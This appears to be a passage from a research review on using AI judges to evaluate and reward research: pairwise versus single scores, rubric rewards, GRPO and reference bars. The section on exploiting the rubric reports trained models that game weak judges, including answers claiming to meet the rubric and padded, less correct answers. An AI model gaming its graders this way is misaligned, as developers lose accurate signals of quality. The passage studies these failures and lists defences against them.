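Comparing answers in pairs worked better than scoring them singly for ordinary answers, but worse for misleading ones. The results on the two datasets are not fully comparable, because Jeong and colleagues computed the single scores differently. For the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces fine gradations. For the ordinary answers, they used the score the model wrote down and counted equal scores as ties. Some of the pairwise format's advantage on ordinary answers may therefore come from coarse single scores.

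Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer, even though the model had chosen it. They therefore had the model write a separate critique of each answer before comparing the two. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78%, while its accuracy on ordinary answers fell from 67% to 64%. The organiser of a large ranking can reuse the critique of a work in every comparison that includes it.

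The pairwise format's disadvantage on misleading pairs shrinks from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for current models. It would matter most where people or systems try to please the judge, for instance if the judge's verdicts were used as rewards in training. Language models also tend to favour ideas described in more detail, so in *LigBench* Wang and colleagues first rewrite every idea under the same four headings: aim, main advance, methods and planned experiments.

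### Using both formats together

*CompareDR* uses some criteria to score reports singly and others to compare them in pairs. It covers 360 reports from nine AI systems on 40 research tasks, each with its own criteria. The judge scores each report from 1 to 5 on about 19 criteria, such as whether a market analysis states its assumptions. It compares pairs of reports on about eight others, mostly about reasoning, synthesis and readability, with five possible verdicts from "clearly worse" to "clearly better".

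One person judged 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them. The single scores alone agreed with this person on 62 pairs, the comparisons alone on 66, and the two together on 69. GPT-5.5, when simply asked which report was better, agreed on 67. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The comparisons also covered different criteria from the single scores and reused some findings from the single scoring, so the test does not isolate the effect of judging reports singly or in pairs.

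A second experiment compares the formats more directly. Wu and colleagues had an AI system write improved, worsened and equivalent versions of 40 reports, following plans that people had reviewed. People then confirmed the direction of each change. A DeepSeek model judged the revisions using either the combined method or single scores on all the same criteria.

| Correctly recognised | Combined method | Single scores only |
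|---|---|---|
| Improvements | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worsened versions | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equivalent versions | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

A scale from 1 to 5 is probably too coarse to show a modest improvement, but a judge that sees two reports together can detect it. Comparisons helped most with readability, the easiest quality to see. The combined method was right in 21 of 25 cases where readability changed, and single scores were right in 6. For changes in evidence, the combined method was right in 8 of 18 cases and single scores in 9. The totals somewhat overstate the accuracy of both methods, because the researchers used the same revisions to choose how large a score difference should count as a change.

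Wang and colleagues combine the formats in another way. They compare a new idea with papers whose review scores are already known, and adjust the idea's score after each comparison with a version of the Elo system from chess:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + K\,(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s' - s)/d}}.$$

Here $s$ is the idea's current score, $s'$ is the paper's score, and $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. $E$ is the expected result, and the constants $K$ and $d$ control how far the scores move. Beating a highly rated paper raises the score more than beating a low-rated one. The papers' scores come from reviewers, which gives the idea's final score a zero point that comparisons alone can't provide.

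### Why experts may be different

Comparing papers cancels differences in leniency between human reviewers, but there are no such differences when a single model scores every paper. Tests with one AI judge can show whether comparing improves its judgment or separates papers that would otherwise tie. They don't measure how much comparisons could help at a conference by canceling differences in leniency among thousands of reviewers.

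Repeated judgments by one model also share its biases. Suppose its opinion of a paper has a fixed error with variance $\beta^2$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ that changes each time. The average of $n$ judgments then has an error variance of

$$\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If $\beta^2$ is 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, a single judgment has an error variance of 1.5, and averaging repeated judgments cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging the judgments of three people, each with an error variance of 1.5, would bring it to 0.5 if their errors were independent, though human reviewers share some biases too. Kurate's pairwise rankings stopped improving after about 15 matches, which is roughly consistent with this formula.

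The work of comparing papers also differs between AI judges and human reviewers. A model does not tire, and it can judge the thousandth pair as carefully as the first, but it has to read both papers again for each comparison. A reviewer who has read four papers can rank them with little extra work. The expense of running an AI judge is therefore a poor guide to which format makes the best use of an expert's time.

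Most of these tests also use human scores as the answer key, although the reliability of those scores is also in question. Assuming four reviews per paper, the correlation of 0.57 between one reviewer and the others in Kurate's data implies that a single score has a reliability of about 0.45, close to the figure for NeurIPS 2014. Even a judge that knew every paper's latent quality would then have a correlation of only about 0.88 with the average score. A judge that shares the reviewers' mistakes could do better on these tests than one that avoids them. The answer key may also favour scoring papers singly over comparing them in pairs, because it is made by averaging single scores. A model that has learned how reviewers use their scale can reproduce those averages without being a better judge of research.

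## Training on judgments of research: relative rewards, rubric rewards and absolute bars

Developers can also use judgments of research to train AI systems that produce it. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some work, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce similar work if the reward was high. This takes many thousands of judgments, more than experts can supply, so developers usually compute the rewards with an AI judge and use experts to train or check it.

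### Turning judgments into numbers

Developers can use regression to train a reward model on absolute scores. The model learns to predict the score an expert would give, usually by minimising the squared error, so its rewards are on the experts' scale.

With pairwise comparisons, they usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward model. The model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a reward $r(x, y)$, and training minimises

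$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_c) - r(x,\,y_r))}},$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the expert chose and $y_r$ the one the expert rejected. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the expert's choice. As in any Bradley–Terry model, the rewards have no zero point. If experts compare only answers to the same prompt, every prompt can also have its own arbitrary offset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that their best model's rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and that a reward means something only next to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts would tie the offsets together. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons also produce better reward models, especially when the answers to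 one prompt are much alike.

With a rubric, a judge decides whether the work meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give "essential" criteria a weight of 1, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. An answer that meets an essential and an optional criterion but misses an important one therefore earns 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. A pass/fail reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests.

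Developers can derive preferences from rubric verdicts, as they can from scores, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference does not show which criteria either answer met. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also got weaker reward models from preferences derived from ratings than from real ones. When annotators had given two answers the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. *PaTaRM* (2025) goes in the opposite direction and uses preferences to train a judge that scores single answers, rewarding it whenever it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

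### The best of a poor batch

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The system writes a batch of answers to one prompt, the judge rewards each of them, and each answer gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the batch's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

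Suppose one batch of three papers scores 3, 3 and 4, and another scores 7, 7 and 8. Subtracting each batch's average leaves −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67 in both. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ then gives −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so training reinforces the 4 as strongly as the 8. Using absolute scores does not prevent this, because subtracting the batch average makes any reward relative.

Reinforcing a paper that scores 4 when the others score 3 can be useful, since a system that writes papers worth 3 has to improve gradually. But it is a mistake when the papers don't really differ in quality. Scores of 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 produce the same advantages as 3, 3 and 4, so in a batch of equally bad papers, training reinforces noise in the judge's scores, or the judge's preference for polished prose, as strongly as it would a real improvement. A system that must always submit something also gets no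 reward for recognising that its experiment failed.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) rewards each research idea with the share of the other ideas in its batch that it beats. The average of these rewards is always one half, so developers cannot use them to tell whether the ideas are getting better or worse.

### Reference papers and the option to decline

Developers could instead compare every paper with a fixed reference paper. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\sigma = 1$, papers worth 3, 3 and 4 would beat a reference worth 6 in 5%, 5% and 12% of comparisons, and papers worth 7, 7 and 8 would beat it in 73%, 73% and 88%. The poor batch would therefore have a lower average win rate. This method also needs only eight comparisons for a batch of eight papers, while comparing every pair takes 28.

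GRPO, however, subtracts the average again, which removes information about the batch's overall quality from the training signal. This makes lucky wins a problem. If each of eight poor papers has a 5% chance of beating the reference, about a third of batches will contain at least one winner. A lone winner gets an advantage of 2.6, the highest possible in a batch of eight.

Subtracting a fixed bar of 6 instead of the batch average would give the poor papers −3, −3 and −2 and the good ones +1, +1 and +2. But the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so training cannot make every answer less likely. Averaged over many batches, subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt does not change the direction of training, only how noisy each step is.

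What does change the direction is an alternative to submitting. Suppose the system may decline to submit a paper and receives a reward of 6, the level of the bar, when it does. If each batch contains one such refusal, the rewards minus the batch average are:

| | Three papers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Papers scoring 3, 3 and 4 | −1, −1, 0 | +2 |
| Papers scoring 7, 7 and 8 | 0, 0, +1 | −1 |

The system learns to hold back poor work and submit good work. But if the bar is too high early on, it may learn to decline every time, and then it produces nothing to improve from.

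Human judges can have a similar option. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could choose "Neither response is valid" when picking a winner was pointless. But Wang and colleagues excluded these judgments from training, so their reward model could not learn the minimum standard for acceptable work from them. The option also makes judgments depend on annotators' leniency again, because each annotator has to decide how bad two responses must be to reject both.

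### A minimum bar before ranking

Another remedy is to give every paper below a minimum bar a reward of zero and rank only the rest. This depends on judging accurately whether each paper meets the bar. If reviewers' leniency and private opinions vary as much as they did at NeurIPS 2014, a paper that is one point below the bar clears it 21% of the time with one review and 8% of the time with three. Among eight such papers, at least one would pass about 85% of the time with one review each, and about 48% of the time with three.

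A minimum bar therefore works best for properties that a computer can check, such as length. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) deduct a full point, the value of the entire rubric, from research plans longer than 750 words. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) train a model by having it compete with other models, and give an answer no reward if it is more than 300 words longer than its opponent's.

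### When everything passes or the standard moves

A pass/fail bar avoids rewarding the best of a poor batch, but it gives the system nothing to learn from when all the answers in a batch pass or all fail. If each of eight answers has a 50% chance of passing, all eight get the same result in fewer than 1% of batches. This rises to 43% of batches when the pass rate is 90% or 10%, and to 92% when it is 99% or 1%.

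Weighted rubrics allow partial credit, which only delays the problem. In one of the training runs in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually received full rubric credit for 41.2% of the prompts. The rewards for those answers could then differ only through other terms, such as a length penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing answers in such cases, since one correct solution can be clearer or more efficient than another, but leave this for future work.

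GRPO's advantage estimates can also be wrong in batches that contain both passes and failures. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when developers keep only these mixed batches, GRPO underestimates the advantage of a correct answer on hard prompts. For example, if answers pass 10% of the time, the advantage of a pass should be 3, but in mixed batches of eight it averages only about 2.1.

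An absolute bar also depends on who applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had several AI judges apply the same medical rubrics to the same answers, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of the criteria, GPT-4o mini 10.3% and Qwen3-30B 37.1%. It is therefore much easier to meet 70% of a rubric under some judges than others. Goel and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-30B as their grader and had it list a plan's weaknesses before grading, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of larger models.

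Developers may also have to change the standard deliberately as the system improves. *RARE* (2026) describes rubrics that change during training. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts without knowing which method had produced each script. They preferred the script produced with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one produced with fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in nine. When a rubric changes, the same score means different things at different times, so developers need a separate test, such as these comparisons, to see whether the system has improved.

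### Comparing the formats as rewards

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the best-matched comparison of ratings and preferences, though it used answers to general prompts, not research. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt and then said which was better and by how much. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The best Bradley–Terry model trained only on the preferences scored 92.7%. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance could produce a difference this small. Training on the ratings first and then the preferences gave 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1%.

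Accounting for preference strength mattered more than the choice of format. A Bradley–Terry model that ignored how strongly annotators preferred an answer scored only 91.5%, and models that read both answers together and named the better one scored 90.0% or less.

Annotators agreed only moderately on the preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Kappa rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs without a clear winner. Filtering judgments of research this way would discard many of the papers on which experts disagree for good reasons.

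Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with plain scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Score guided by an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
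| Score guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Score guided by an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric-guided judge read the criteria and then gave a single overall score. In the wider experiments, this worked better than adding up fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues call brittle. Generic criteria used for every prompt also did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

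A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. HealthBench also favours rubrics because it grades answers by rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the relative gain over plain scores was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench in the same experiments.

### How much less noisy are comparisons?

Zhao and colleagues make a much stronger claim for comparisons, which is that they have 4.5 times less noise than scores. Experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-14B, another small model, then scored the pieces and compared pairs of them. Its scores were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings ($R^2 = 0.003$). When the experts rated a piece one point higher, the model's score rose by only 0.028 points on average. Zhao and colleagues divide by this slope to estimate the noise of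 a ranking based on scores:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.707}{0.028} \approx 35.7.$$

For comparisons, they estimate the noise at 7.85. Under Thurstone's model, the scores would put two pieces one point apart in the right order 51% of the time and the comparisons 55% of the time, both close to chance. The ratio is also very uncertain. If the line was fitted to one average score per piece, the slope is less than two standard errors from zero, and a slope twice as large would halve the ratio.

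The training results are closer too. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and measured how often its answers won on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

| Reward in training | Win rate after 100 steps | Win rate after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a reward model | 41.3% | 49.0% |
| Wins against Qwen2.5-14B | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| Wins against Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 51.2% |
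| Wins against Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Wins against opponents of similar strength | 46.2% | 51.2% |

The model trained on comparisons had a clear lead after 100 steps, but by step 500 the model trained on scores beat two of the three fixed opponents. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the scores came from a Bradley–Terry model that had itself learned from human preferences, and a different model judged the comparisons.

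One run that concentrated on the opponent closest in strength shows a danger of relying on a single reference. The model's win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in the opponent, but they had generated all the opponents' answers in advance, so those answers could not have become worse. The model may instead have learned to beat one opponent in ways that one judge rewarded. Fixed reference papers could have the same effect, but replacing them regularly would change the standard.

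### Training on research plans and ideas

Goel and colleagues applied rubric rewards to research plans. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten criteria that a good plan should meet. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for 6,872 machine learning goals, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Only the grader had access to the criteria. A plan got credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort.

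Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing a model's plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, and the model's average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. Experts judged the trained model's plans sounder 72.5% of the time and more likely to lead to good results 73.4% of the time, but clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time and more feasible only 36.4%.

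This is the best evidence that rubric rewards can improve research work as judged by experts. However, nobody carried out the plans, and Goel and colleagues did not train a version on plain scores or comparisons. They also trained a smaller model with parts of the reward removed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans met 29.7% of the criteria after training with the full reward, 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Since Claude graded with both parts, the test favoured the version trained on both.

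Tong and colleagues used comparisons instead. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and a similar time, and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. In the tests, a prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the order of the papers was swapped. Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Its accuracy at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review score also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%, although it was trained only on citations.

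A smaller version of this judge then served as the reward for a model that proposes follow-up ideas to published papers. In a majority vote of three AI models, the trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement over an even 50% did not require learning from citations. The trained model's ideas also beat those of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro 54.2% of the time, but these were the same three models that voted.

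No expert judged the ideas, and nobody tested them. The reward may also teach a model to choose popular topics or promise broad applications, since a judge that reads only a title and abstract cannot check whether an idea would work. Tong and colleagues chose comparisons because they think comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one. They did not train a version on single scores, so their results do not test that assumption.

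### Exploiting the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly received credit and counted how many of those credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

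| Share of new credits that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. HealthBench scores for the medical model peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred points that the answers did not state, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

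Goel and colleagues observed a similar pattern with research plans. The copy of the model that graded the plans gave higher and higher grades throughout training, but after about 120 steps the grades from Claude Sonnet 4 no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The copy's grades for efficiency improved while Claude's got worse, which fits the experts' low opinion of the plans' feasibility. They therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results.

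A system can also exploit the rubric without fooling the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original for 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

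The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric for research papers could easily have the same flaw. It might ask for error bars, a comparison with earlier methods and a section on limitations, but a paper with a wrong conclusion can include all three. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of AI models and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting.

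In *OPD Before RL*, some answers included claims that they were correct or met the rubric, and the judge could reward them for it. As a check, the researchers had a judge regrade these answers and told it to ignore such claims and quote the supporting text for each criterion about content.

Several proposed defences change the rubric or the way developers monitor training:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the system cannot keep aiming at the same criteria. A stronger judge also grades the answers every 20 steps. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two judges, because a constant difference in leniency would not grow.
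- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.
- *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots in commercial use, computes rewards from single answers but checks the results with a model that compares answers in pairs. Both models learned from the same kind of preferences, so they may share some biases.
- *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for problems with known answers worked better than either alone.

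### What experts made of AI-produced papers

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a research system on scores, rubrics and comparisons in turn and then has experts judge the results. This is true both of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and of research in general. In a study of a related question, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge complete papers by an AI system. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 for each. An author of each original submission then reviewed the resulting paper.

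The question closest to alignment came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other question was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

| | Personas | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
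| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

If these papers formed a batch, the one on personas would win and receive a positive advantage, even though its reviewer called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". A rubric that rewards papers for what they contain might also be too generous, because the agents ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and supplied code to reproduce their results, but lacked the judgment to see that small or artificial datasets could not support their conclusions. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so an automated minimum bar would have rejected them before any expert read them.

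Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar results.

The agents also had AI reviewers to guide them, with mixed success. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research could make rapid progress possible through reinforcement learning. But they cannot tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have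 rejected any paper, because both papers deserved rejection.
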